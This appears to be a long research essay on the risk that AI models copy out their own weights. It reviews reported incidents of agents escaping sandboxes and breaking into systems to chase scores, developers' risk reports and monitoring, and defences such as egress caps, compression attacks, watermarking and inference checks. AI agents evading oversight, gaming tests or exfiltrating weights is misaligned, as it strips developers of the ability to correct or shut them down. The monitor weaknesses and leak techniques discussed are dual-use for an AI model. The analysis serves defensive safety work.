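On one reading, these incidents are weak evidence about self-exfiltration because leaving a sandbox takes a model no closer to its weights. Most of the agents went out to the public internet. In Anthropic's four incidents, even the sandbox was part of a partner's environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the company's internal security was not a factor in the three it reported in July. It also advises partners to block all outside connections from a test environment except to the model's API, which means the model runs elsewhere. The models in AISI's test presumably also ran outside the test environment, since Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish those models' weights. None of the systems that these agents are known to have reached held the agents' weights.

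The second reading looks at the skills involved. At Hugging Face, agents that had no map of the network worked out how the machines were connected, which credentials opened which systems, and where the private data was. A model trying to copy out its own weights would need the same kinds of facts about its developer. Because Hugging Face was a working company with real security, the incident is better evidence than AISI's simulated networks that agents can learn an unfamiliar system by exploring it.

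This doesn't show that the agents could have done the same with a system built to protect weights. They got into Hugging Face partly by using credentials that its users had accidentally made public, and hundreds of agents were working in parallel. Even so, they spent days investigating a scorer that didn't exist.

Each reading is right for a different kind of agent. For a model in a customer's or partner's sandbox, the separation of the machines matters most, and an escape changes little. The skills matter more for a model inside its developer's research network, and the OpenAI incident is the only one of these in which agents are known to have targeted their developer's own systems. By 19 July, they controlled a cluster on the side where agents' commands run, and they had tokens for the services that control access to other systems. They would still have had to find out where the weights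 were and whether any of those tokens gave access to them. They also set off the alert that ended the run that same day, which suggests that monitoring may work best when agents approach valuable systems.

### What the disclosures say about weights

None of these disclosures reports that an agent copied its weights or tried to. OpenAI says it responded by shutting down the research models' workloads and locking down their weights by 23 July. It then moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys. The research environment had therefore held copies of the weights, but OpenAI does not say in its account of the break-in whether the agents could have read them. The outside investigation can't settle this because it did not cover the break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

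Anthropic's list of wider security work, most of it done before July, includes cutting the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. A developer would sensibly take such precautions after any serious break-in, so neither company's precautions are evidence that an agent had come close to the weights.

The lack of a reported attempt is weak evidence about what these models would do with a real opportunity. Suppose that none of AISI's 122 runs included an attempt to reach the weights. If the runs were independent and equally likely to include one, the true rate could still be as high as 2.4%, since

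0.976¹²² ≈ 0.05.

If AISI divided the runs evenly among the seven models, each model had only about 17 runs, and a rate of 16% for any one model would still be compatible with seeing none. These limits apply only to runs like AISI's, where the weights were presumably out of reach, so they do not show how often a model would take the weights if it could.

The agents also had no reason to want their weights, since a copy of the model would not have helped them pass the test. Their behaviour shows that agents can spend days breaking rules for a score without attempting self-exfiltration, and Anthropic found no sign in its incidents of goals beyond the assigned task. This is mildly reassuring about models that pursue their tasks too hard, but it is hardly informative about a model with goals of its own, which might recognise that it was a bad time to act and do nothing.

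The events at OpenAI on 19 July came closest to giving agents a real opportunity to copy their own weights. OpenAI could clarify what happened from its records, which should show what the exposed tokens gave access to and whether anyone used them to list or open stored checkpoints. If the tokens gave access to the weights and the agents left them alone, the incident would be the best evidence so far of how such agents behave when they can reach their weights. If the tokens didn't give access, it would instead be evidence that the weights were kept separate from the agents.

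## What developers conclude in their own risk assessments

OpenAI's records from July could show whether its agents were able to open their own weights, but outsiders can't read those records. They have to rely on what companies choose to publish about how they store their weights and who can access them. Anthropic has published the most on this question, in a series of risk reports on how its own models could cause severe harm. Since 2025, it has listed "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" as one of the pathways to such harm. The reports reuse much of the same text, so changes between them are easy to see.

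### One pathway, several reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 as practice for duties the company might face later. It describes a pathway in which a model copies its own or another model's weights to an outside server, sets up the software to run them there, then buys or steals more computing power. Even if the escaped copy couldn't support itself, criminals might find the weights easier to steal from that server.

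Anthropic wrote that leaking the weights undetected would take "considerable planning and knowledge of our systems". The model would need only a few highly suspicious actions to start the leak, so Anthropic would have few chances to stop it. To keep running undetected outside Anthropic's systems, the model would then need sustained effort at tasks near or beyond Opus 4's limits.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview grade each reason for expecting little harm as a strong, moderate or weak mitigating factor.

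| Reason for expecting little harm | Opus 4 (2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to try | moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Anthropic would probably notice | strong | moderate | weak |
| An escaped copy could do limited harm | moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Security around the weights | moderate | weak | weak |
| The model would struggle to support itself outside | moderate | weak | not listed |

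For Mythos Preview, the security grade also covers other measures that block actions, as well as monitoring after the fact.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, covers all the company's models and several kinds of catastrophe. It lists the same pathways as the Opus 4.6 report and gives the same overall rating for sabotage, "very low but not negligible". In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

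The three grades that fell had depended most on the model's weaknesses. In 2025, Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, and it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning. Anthropic therefore expected it to fail visibly much more often than it succeeded, perhaps in front of the employee using it. By April 2026, Mythos Preview could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days.

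The lower security grade does not necessarily mean that the controls got worse, since a control that stops a clumsy agent may not stop a skilled one. In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) had already limited its claim of fairly strong assurance to agents that were below the level of a human expert or had limited knowledge of its systems. It thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that an Opus 4 agent with a typical technical employee's permissions could get its weights out without being stopped, but it had not tested this directly.

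### The case for Mythos Preview

Anthropic found no sign that Mythos Preview had hidden goals that would lead it to escape. It argued that a serious incident would probably require an unusual trigger to make the model misbehave and something else to make the new copy cooperate, and that both would be hard to arrange subtly. It considered recklessness the most likely cause. A model stuck on a long, difficult task might decide that running a copy elsewhere would help. Anthropic had already seen Mythos Preview ignore instructions to get around smaller obstacles.

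Anthropic expected a reckless model to act openly. Its monitoring had found the model being dishonest about reckless workarounds, or trying to hide them, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions. That rate would still allow up to 200 cases in 100 million completions.

Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview would probably reveal in its written reasoning any plan to copy itself out, and that its first attempt might fail. A failed attempt would probably set off the monitoring and give staff time to add protection. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had thought it "very likely" that the model would reveal its plan, but only "more likely than not" that monitoring would catch a failed attempt. So by April it was slightly more confident in its monitoring, even though it gave monitoring a lower grade as a factor. The model had changed more than the monitoring, as Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at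 keeping its intentions out of its reasoning.

Another weakness is that Anthropic's main monitoring system reviews transcripts after the model has acted. In the same report, Anthropic calls this kind of monitoring unsuitable for actions that can't be undone, and gives copying out weights as an example of an attack that can do great damage quickly.

Anthropic also argued that a misaligned model would probably attack more than once and so give the monitors several chances. Suppose that a model has *n* good opportunities and attacks at each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability of exactly one attack is

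*np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

If the model independently attacks with probability *p* at each of *n* opportunities, the probability of exactly one attack is highest when *p* = 1/*n*. That maximum is 44% for three opportunities and falls towards 37% as the number grows. Anthropic concluded that the model was more likely to attack either never or at least twice.

That is correct, but it doesn't show that a model that attacks once will probably attack again. If a model has many opportunities, *n*, and attacks at each with probability *p* = 1/*n*, it never attacks in 37% of cases, attacks once in 37% and attacks more than once in 26%. So 58% of the cases with any attack have only one, and that share is higher if the model attacks less often. Repeated attacks are more likely than a single attack only if the model attacks more than about 1.26 times on average. A model may also need to succeed at self-exfiltration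 only once.

Anthropic judged that its security made any given escape attempt "somewhat unlikely to succeed". It also argued that an escaped Claude would struggle to cause major or irreversible damage, and that the lessons from catching an attempt would arguably outweigh the damage from a successful escape.

Whether that trade is favourable depends on how often Anthropic would catch the model. To break even, each catch would need to be worth a ninth of the damage from an escape if Anthropic caught nine attempts in ten, and as much as the full damage if it caught half. Because monitoring is graded as weak, Anthropic can't be sure that the true rate is closer to nine in ten than to half.

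### Motive, ignorance and barriers

Anthropic does not grade the model's ignorance as a separate mitigating factor. The reports for all three models include the sentence about planning and knowledge only in their description of the pathway. But Anthropic relies on the model's ignorance in assessing two of the factors it does grade. In the pilot, it graded security on the assumption that the agent was less skilled than an expert or didn't know the systems well. In the Mythos Preview report, it acknowledged weaknesses in its monitoring but thought the model was unlikely to exploit them, because the model did not know about them and had no feedback to practise with.

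Monitoring and security are also the two factors that Anthropic graded as weak. They would weaken further if Mythos Preview learnt everything about its developer's systems, but the two moderate factors, lack of motive and limited harm, would change little. Anthropic's case therefore depends mainly on lack of motive. If the model acquired a strong motive to escape, Anthropic would have to rely on the two weak factors and on an escaped copy doing little harm, which also depends partly on the copy's motives.

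Uncertainty about a model's motive can matter more than uncertainty about its knowledge. Suppose, for illustration, that a poorly informed model's attempt to copy out its weights has a 20% chance of success. Perfect knowledge could raise that chance at most fivefold, to 100%. But the chance that the model tries at all could plausibly be one in 10,000 or one in ten, and the risk would be a thousand times greater in the second case.

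The evidence on motive is only moderately strong. An automated tester gave Opus 4 many staged chances to escape that looked likely to succeed, but the model never tried on its own initiative. It tried only in unusual conversations that persuaded it, over many turns, that leaving was the ethical choice. But when a test began with Opus 4 already running on an outside server, it was very likely to pursue whatever goals its new prompt set, and it seemed unlikely to delete itself or report what had happened. Anthropic concluded that the model did not regard unauthorised operation as a problem once it was under way. A model that is averse to escaping would therefore not necessarily be safe if it did escape.

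Anthropic's alignment tests can also miss a problem. In one exercise, the company trained a model to start putting flaws into code only after using the same memory file over several sessions. The team auditing the model did not find this behaviour, but Anthropic's monitoring and its checks on training data both detected it.

Even a well-informed model may not be able to use what it knows. A METR tester looked for ways past Anthropic's monitoring, and the best strategy evaded the monitor almost every time. When models wrote the attacks, with varying amounts of information about that strategy, the monitor caught 14 of 15 groups of attacks. The test was small and used models from early 2026, but it suggests that those models lacked skill as well as information. Models' skill has improved quickly since then.

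### What a model sees when it works for its developer

Most of Anthropic's analysis concerns its own staff's use of its models. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic expected a substantial share of the catastrophic risk from sabotage to come from this internal use, for four reasons. Its models are likely to get many of their most powerful tools first in internal use. Internal use is also where goals such as self-preservation are most likely to become relevant, where large amounts of computing power are easiest to obtain, and where sabotage could do most to change the course of AI development.

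A model used internally may also read code and documents that no customer has. A customer's coding agent sees the customer's files and its own sandbox, but Anthropic uses Mythos Preview for research, model training, security and the safeguards on its products. Anthropic runs automatic tests to check that new infrastructure code follows its security rules, such as a rule that two machines must not exchange traffic. An agent that maintains such a test would learn the rule by reading it. Anthropic also has Mythos Preview look for weaknesses in its sandboxes, which helps the company repair them but means the model finds each weakness before staff know about it.

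Staff permissions add to what an agent can find. In the pilot, Anthropic wrote that most of its technical employees could collect substantial amounts of sensitive information and could use Claude agents with similar access. Mythos Preview could not manage access controls, but it occasionally got relatively sensitive access. It also had the opportunity to do most of what the pathways require, so Anthropic could not rule any of them out on the basis of the model's limited permissions alone.

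These permissions make it hard to say what kind of attacker the model is. Anthropic designed its protection for weights to stop most criminals and unsophisticated insiders. It did not claim to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. A model that works under an employee's account may know much of what that employee knows, so whether Anthropic's controls cover it depends on whose account it is using.

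Copies of a model do not automatically share what they learn. Each session starts afresh unless information carries over through a channel such as a file, a message or a change to shared code. Anthropic monitors many of these channels and thinks someone would probably notice if a large piece of harmful information spread to hundreds of copies over a few days. A copy that learnt where the weights were would therefore have to act within its own session or leave a note that staff might find.

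Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* gives reasons to expect this limit to weaken. Companies may give agents lasting memory, context from more of the organisation, or the ability to keep learning while they work. According to Redwood Research, the Mythos Preview report was the only company risk report to explicitly discuss how misalignment might spread between deployed copies. The messages OpenAI's agents exchanged in July show that information can spread this way.

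### The August report

When a company keeps its strongest model for internal use, the model most able to exploit knowledge of the company's systems also has the best view of them. Anthropic disclosed in August that it was doing this. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Its report covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

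In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. A model that can do more of a researcher's work will probably also get more of the access that researchers have.

In August, Anthropic grouped self-exfiltration with rogue internal deployment and argued that it would catch either one and could then limit the harm. Much of this argument depends on another of its claims, that current models have little ability to deceive or evade the people and systems overseeing them. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if that one were wrong.

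Mowshowitz accepted that claim for now but was not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop self-exfiltration in future. He also rejected the argument that Anthropic could limit the harm afterwards, seeing no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2 would not be "quite bad". His objection has force because a developer loses the power to shut a model down when the weights leave, as Leike argued in 2023. Detecting an escape after that point is therefore much less helpful.

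Mowshowitz also questioned whether Anthropic would notice. The company learnt of its own models' break-ins only when it searched old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. Those break-ins began in a partner's test environments, so they are indirect evidence of how well Anthropic monitors agents on its own machines. But they show that serious misbehaviour can go unread in a company's logs for months.

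### What METR could check

Anthropic wrote these reports about its own products and removed some passages from the public versions. METR reviewed several of them with more access than the public has. It saw drafts with and without the redactions for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It had an unredacted version and other material from the company for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Opus 4.6. METR found that the Opus 4.6 report generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places. It made the same judgement about a revised version that Anthropic shared in March.

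METR has also disagreed with Anthropic, which argued in its general February report that the risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text and wrote an updated review to cover the changes. METR rejected the argument despite having access to Anthropic's private evidence, though the disagreement was not about self-exfiltration.

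A reviewer who reads an unredacted report can check whether the argument makes sense and whether the redactions hide anything important. But somebody has to try to defeat the safeguards to find out whether they work. According to METR (2026), its tester did this at Anthropic, acting in place of a model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Monitors that had also read the tester's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the tester did.

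A model may be most likely to get caught while working out what it doesn't know, because its planning is visible to monitors. This advantage lasts only while models have to plan in monitored text. A model that already knew the weaknesses, or could find them without writing down its reasoning, would reveal much less. The exercise tested the monitoring rather than the controls around the weights, so it does not show how likely an informed model would be to copy them out.

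METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) assessed the risk of rogue deployments by AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between mid-February and mid-March. Rogue deployments require some of the same knowledge of a company's systems as copying out weights, but they can happen without the weights leaving the company. METR said that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

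In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews of risk reports. The Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, had not requested one when the August report came out.

### Replication as a threshold at three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all once treated some form of replication as an ability that should trigger a response, and all three later changed their approach. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, counted a model's ability to self-exfiltrate under OpenAI's current security as a sign of the highest level of risk from autonomous models. The April 2025 revision replaced that autonomy category. It made AI self-improvement a tracked category, which can delay a release, and placed "autonomous replication and adaptation" in a separate group of research categories.

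OpenAI's reason was that a tracked category had to meet five criteria. The harm had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said the research categories could lead to severe harm but did not yet meet the criteria, and that it would keep working on ways to test for them.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, included a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. The February 2025 version replaced this with levels of "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the first level if it is so good at working out its deployment setting and evading basic oversight that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control. Of all these thresholds, this one comes closest to covering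 self-locating knowledge, because it concerns whether a model can work out and use facts about its situation, while a replication threshold concerns what the model could do with its weights once it had them.

Anthropic turned its replication threshold into a checkpoint in October 2024. A model that crossed it would get more testing, but not automatically stricter safeguards. By version 3.4 (2026), risk reports had become central to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The general February report covers four categories of catastrophic risk: two kinds of chemical and biological weapons risk, automated research, and sabotage by AI models. Self-exfiltration is now one pathway within the sabotage category.

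Anthropic may be content with this partly because it consistently graded the harm an escaped model could do as limited compared with the harm from most other pathways, such as a model undermining safety research from inside the company. Leike, too, had ranked replication as a secondary concern. Anthropic is still interested in the subject and ran its own replication experiments in October 2026.

The main drawback of dropping the replication threshold is that a large improvement need not trigger a response. The threshold might have forced one after the jump between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 in Air and colleagues' experiment. But those agents could already read the weights, so the threshold would have been triggered by skill at installing models, not by any sign that a company's own weights were in danger.

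Mowshowitz accepts that companies sometimes need to loosen such rules, but thinks they should need much stronger reasons to do so than they do now, particularly when a model is about to cross a threshold. Any threshold, including those that replaced replication, gives outsiders little assurance if the company can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient.

In both the pilot and the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic listed findings that would cast doubt on its conclusions. One was that a model not substantially more capable than the one under review could exfiltrate weights, or other data of similar size under similar protection. Because other data would count, Anthropic could test this safely by filling a file as large as a model with meaningless data, protecting it in the same way, and asking an agent with an ordinary employee's access to get it out. Running the test once with a description of the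 systems and once without would also measure how much knowing the systems helps the agent.

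## Defences that work even if the model knows where its weights are

A model that had read a full description of its developer's systems would know which machines hold its weights, which accounts can open the weight files and how the networks connect. It would still need permission to read the files and enough time to send out several terabytes before anybody stopped it. A developer can make both hard to get without hiding anything from the model.

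### Controls on access

In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists ten main controls that protect its weights. Six are most relevant against a well-informed model, and each makes a different kind of knowledge less useful.

| Control | What it does | Knowledge that helps less |
|---|---|---|
| Second-person approval | Another employee has to approve a request for access to weights | Who has access |
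| Network source rules | Sensitive systems reject valid credentials that someone uses from the wrong network location | Which accounts and credentials work |
| Short sessions | Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour | Which accounts and credentials work |
| Network segmentation | Barriers separate sensitive systems from less sensitive ones | How the sandbox relates to the machines with the weights |
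| Storage restrictions | Cloud rules stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter | How to run the weights elsewhere |
| Egress limits | The network caps how fast data can leave | Where the weights are |

Requiring a second person to approve any copying of the weights weakens the simplest of the routes Leike described, in which a model persuades or tricks one employee into copying them. Suppose a model could win over one employee in 20. If the second employee decided independently, the model would succeed with only one pair in 400. In practice the decisions would be linked, because an employee the model had fooled would pass on a convincing reason for the request, and a busy colleague might approve it as routine.

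Source rules and short sessions both deal with stolen credentials. Anthropic wants source rules to make a stolen token useless on the thief's own machines. They would do much less against an agent that already works inside an approved network, because its requests come from an approved source. Requiring a new login every hour limits how long a token found in an old file stays useful, but an agent working under an employee's account may get a fresh session whenever the employee logs in. Segmentation should work in both cases if the barriers are where the developer thinks they are, though AISI's exercise on its own cloud platform suggests they may not be.

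Three of the other four controls are hardware security keys, a list of approved devices and a list of software allowed on them. These mainly stop outsiders from taking over an employee's account or laptop, and an agent that an employee starts on an approved laptop is already past them. The fourth is central security monitoring. Anthropic listed the same ten controls again in August. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the public version leaves out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six.

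Controls on weights do not stop people from using a model without permission. According to the same commentary, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained an API key in April 2026 that gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had accessed any weights. It could cut off the contractors because it still controlled the servers. Leike thought a developer would lose that control if a model exfiltrated itself.

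### RAND's levels and the attackers developers exclude

RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels for protecting model weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* summarises them by the attackers that a system at each level can stop.

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals who look for easy targets and put in moderate effort |
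| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

Anthropic describes its protection by naming attackers instead of a RAND level. Its ASL-3 standard covers most attackers without state backing, including hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that can chain together previously unknown flaws. Until May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised.

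*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside assessment from 2026, rates the frontier companies at roughly SL3. That rating looks slightly generous for Anthropic, because SL3 covers insider threats and Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it aims to stop. This matters for self-exfiltration if a misaligned model is best treated as an insider, as Shah and colleagues propose.

The higher levels are mostly recommendations so far. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Google DeepMind's framework has recommended protection up to about SL4 for models that could do AI research almost without people. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every policy it compared commits the developer to protecting weights against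 more sophisticated thieves as models become more dangerous.

In August, Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. It expected stopping them to get harder because new computing power comes from providers whose security varies, attackers gain from better models faster than defences mature, and closing off legitimate ways to extract a model's abilities makes theft more attractive by comparison.

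### Why the size of the weights helps

In 2024, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued that limiting uploads can protect model weights because they are unusually large files. Most other secrets are small enough to leave a network among ordinary traffic. If a data centre can send out only a little more data than its customers need, an attacker who knows exactly where the weights are and controls every inference server there still can't get them out quickly.

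A cap on outgoing data is also relatively easy to enforce, since counting the bytes on a cable doesn't require judging which requests are legitimate. Redwood Research suggested using several independent counters and a cable that is physically too slow to carry all the data out of the building in a short time.

In the most ambitious version of the argument, the servers would send out less data over the model's whole life than the weights contain. Redwood Research imagined a future model with 100 terabytes (TB) of weights that writes a book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, or 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. The servers could compress this text heavily before sending it. A weaker model, one the company would not mind losing, would run both inside and outside the protected area. Because it could predict most of the text, the servers would need to send only the information it could not predict.

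At 0.1 bits per token, an optimistic figure, all 8 billion books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. In a small experiment, Redwood Research got slightly below one bit per token. At one bit, the books would take up 100 TB, as much as the weights. Redwood gave the plan a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break in physically, and a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence.

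More recent figures count against the ambitious version. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A cap set just above normal traffic would then delay a thief by only one day. The researchers compressed real chatbot conversations to 18% of their size with a general-purpose model, and to 9% with add-ons that specialised the model by topic. Compressing the text would allow a lower cap, which would extend the delay to about five and ten days respectively.

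Even at 9%, a year of such text comes to about 33 TB, many times the size of the model. The lifetime total is therefore too large to prevent the weights from being copied out of a company with that much traffic, although the 1 TB a day covers all of OpenAI's models, some of which matter less. A cap can still give staff time to notice an attack and respond.

The researchers also tried a far more extreme scheme, in which a small model drafts an answer and then improves it using ten yes-or-no answers from a large one. If it worked every time, it would extend the delay to about 250 days. In tests it fixed between 7% and 72% of the problems the small model had got wrong, depending on the subject, so it isn't ready for customers.

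Caps on outgoing data give little protection to small files. Some organisations add a private adapter, a small set of extra weights, to a public model. A 100-megabyte adapter would take 2.4 hours to copy out under a cap of one gigabyte (GB) a day. The smaller open-weight models would not be much safer. The 119 GB of Qwen weights that Air and colleagues' agents copied would take only 12 days at 10 GB a day.

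### How long a slow leak takes

An attacker can't use the whole cap for long. A reader of *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* pointed out that somebody would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. What matters is the leak rate, the amount of data that the attacker can send out each day without stopping the normal service. The time to copy out a model is then

time = size / (compression factor × leak rate).

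Take 2 TB of weights and a leak rate of 10 GB a day, which is 1% of a terabyte of daily traffic. Without compression, the leak takes

2,000 GB / (1 × 10 GB per day) = 200 days.

If the attacker can first shrink the weights sixteenfold, it takes

2,000 GB / (16 × 10 GB per day) = 12.5 days.

The extra time protects the weights only if somebody is watching for an attack. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so an attack that lasts *T* days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. The table applies this formula to the two durations above.

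| Chance of detection per day | Unnoticed for 200 days | Unnoticed for 12.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 99% |
| 1% | 13% | 88% |
| 5% | less than 0.01% | 53% |

At 0.1% a day, the figure that Brown and colleagues use, the cap achieves little even against uncompressed weights. At 5%, it makes an uncompressed leak hopeless, but an attacker who compresses the weights has about an even chance. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the formula also ignores an advantage for the defender, since a more active attacker will probably be easier to detect.

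### The objection from compression

Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* (2024), argued that defenders who rely on the size of the weights on disk overestimate their protection. Companies already compress models, but they need the compressed models to run quickly and well, whereas a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with some further training. Brown and Mazeika reported compressing models up to sixteenfold with little loss, enough to cut the time for a theft from months to days.

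In the full study, published in January 2026, Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model, from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used in its original training. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. When a leading conventional method compressed the model to about the same size, it scored 23.5%, no better than guessing.

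The result for a larger model was much weaker. At about 1.5 bits per parameter, Qwen2-7B's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%. The researchers had retrained it on only 50 million tokens, so more training might have recovered some of the loss. They suspect that large models are easier to compress, because the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters changed very little at 0.1 bits per parameter, but they did not test how well that compressed model worked. Nobody has published such a test on a frontier model.

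Sixteenfold compression also assumes that the weights start at 16 bits per parameter, but many companies serve models at eight or four. If the 2 TB of weights in the example were already at eight bits, compressing them to 1.15 bits per parameter would shrink them only sevenfold, and the leak would take 29 days instead of 12.5.

The time saved by compressing the weights also depends on what the service sends out. Brown and colleagues model a system like GPT-4, with 3.6 TB of weights. They assume a compression factor of 32, which they call extreme. Their other assumptions imply the leak rates and times below.

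| What the average user receives | Leak rate per day | Uncompressed | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 31 GB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 607 GB | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

The fall from months to days applies to a service that also produces images. If the service sent out only text, the theft would still take half a year. This suggests an inexpensive defence, which Brown and colleagues also mention. A company can generate images and speech on separate machines and let the servers that hold its language model send out only text.

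### Marking the weights

Brown and colleagues tested three ways of changing the weights themselves to make theft harder or easier to trace. Training a model to resist compression raised the size of the compressed copy by only 3% to 10%. A 10% increase would extend a 12.5-day transfer to less than 14 days.

Another defence rearranges the weights at intervals without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Redwood Research had also suggested this. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could undo the rearrangement for a single layer with little effort, though recovering a whole model that way seemed much harder.

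The researchers thought a forensic watermark was the most promising defence. The developer makes tiny changes to a copy's weights to record when and on which server it was running. Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it without error after training the model further. They did not test it against someone trying to remove it, and the test with further training does not settle whether the mark would survive sixteenfold compression.

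A watermark can help after the weights have been copied out, but it doesn't prevent the copying. If a person stole them, it can help the company find the weak point in its security and take the thief to court. If the model copied itself out, the watermark could confirm that a model running elsewhere is the copy and show which server it came from, but the developer would still have to persuade whoever is hosting the copy to shut it down.

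### Checking answers against a trusted rerun

If a cap lets only customers' answers through, an attacker has to send the weights out inside those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, published in November 2025, describes a way to check for this. A model's choice of words is partly random, but a number called the seed fixes the random part. The developer logs each request, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server reruns a random sample of the requests with the same seeds and compares the results with the logged answers, token by token.

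An honest server should produce almost the same text as the rerun. Small differences remain because computers round numbers and a busy server may add them up in a different order. In the tests, this left more than one plausible token at about 2% of positions. An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion can use only this variation.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the information that could leak to less than 0.5% of the original amount, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. For a 1 TB model and 1,000 GB of traffic a day, the minimum time rises from about one day to more than 200. Compressing the weights sixteenfold would cut that to about 12.5 days, which is still longer than the one day needed with neither the check nor compression.

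The false alarm rate is harder to assess. The paper gives it as below 1% in its summary and as 0.01% in its list of contributions. Even the lower figure is a problem at scale if it applies to single tokens. A terabyte of text a day is roughly 500 billion tokens, and flagging 0.01% of them would produce 50 million flags. Checking only a sample would reduce the number, but staff still couldn't investigate every flag. The paper leaves each developer to decide how to combine the flags.

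Checking takes fairly little computing time. The trusted server already has the full answer, so it can process all the tokens together, which is typically three to ten times as fast as producing them one at a time. The server can also be slow and isolated, since no customer is waiting for it.

### Adding up evidence over many answers

A patient attacker could keep any single answer from looking suspicious. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (October 2026), Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr therefore combine the evidence from many answers. They first measure how often a trusted server's answers contain mismatches that are hard to explain by rounding. The monitor then starts with a score of one, raises it after each answer with such a mismatch, and lowers it after each answer without one.

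Suppose that 20% of honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch. The monitor could multiply the score by 3 after each of these and by 0.5 after each of the others. On an honest server, the average multiplier is

0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow. A theorem in probability, Ville's inequality, then limits the chance that it ever reaches 200 to one in 200, however long the monitor runs. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set their alarm at 200. They allow another 0.5% for errors in measuring the honest rate, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 1%.

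If a leak raised the share of suspicious answers from 20% to 60%, the score would typically reach 200 after about 14 answers. If the leak raised the share only to 30%, the monitor would need about 190 answers, even with the best choice of multipliers. The real monitor adjusts its multipliers as it goes and averages seven such scores, each with a different standard for what counts as suspicious.

The researchers tested the monitor on four open-weight models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each setting. No honest stream set off the monitor. When the attacker did not know the seed, the monitor caught every attack stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers. For comparison, they turned the November check into a simple alarm that went off at the first token in its most suspicious category. That alarm missed all of these attacks and went off on at least 98% of honest streams.

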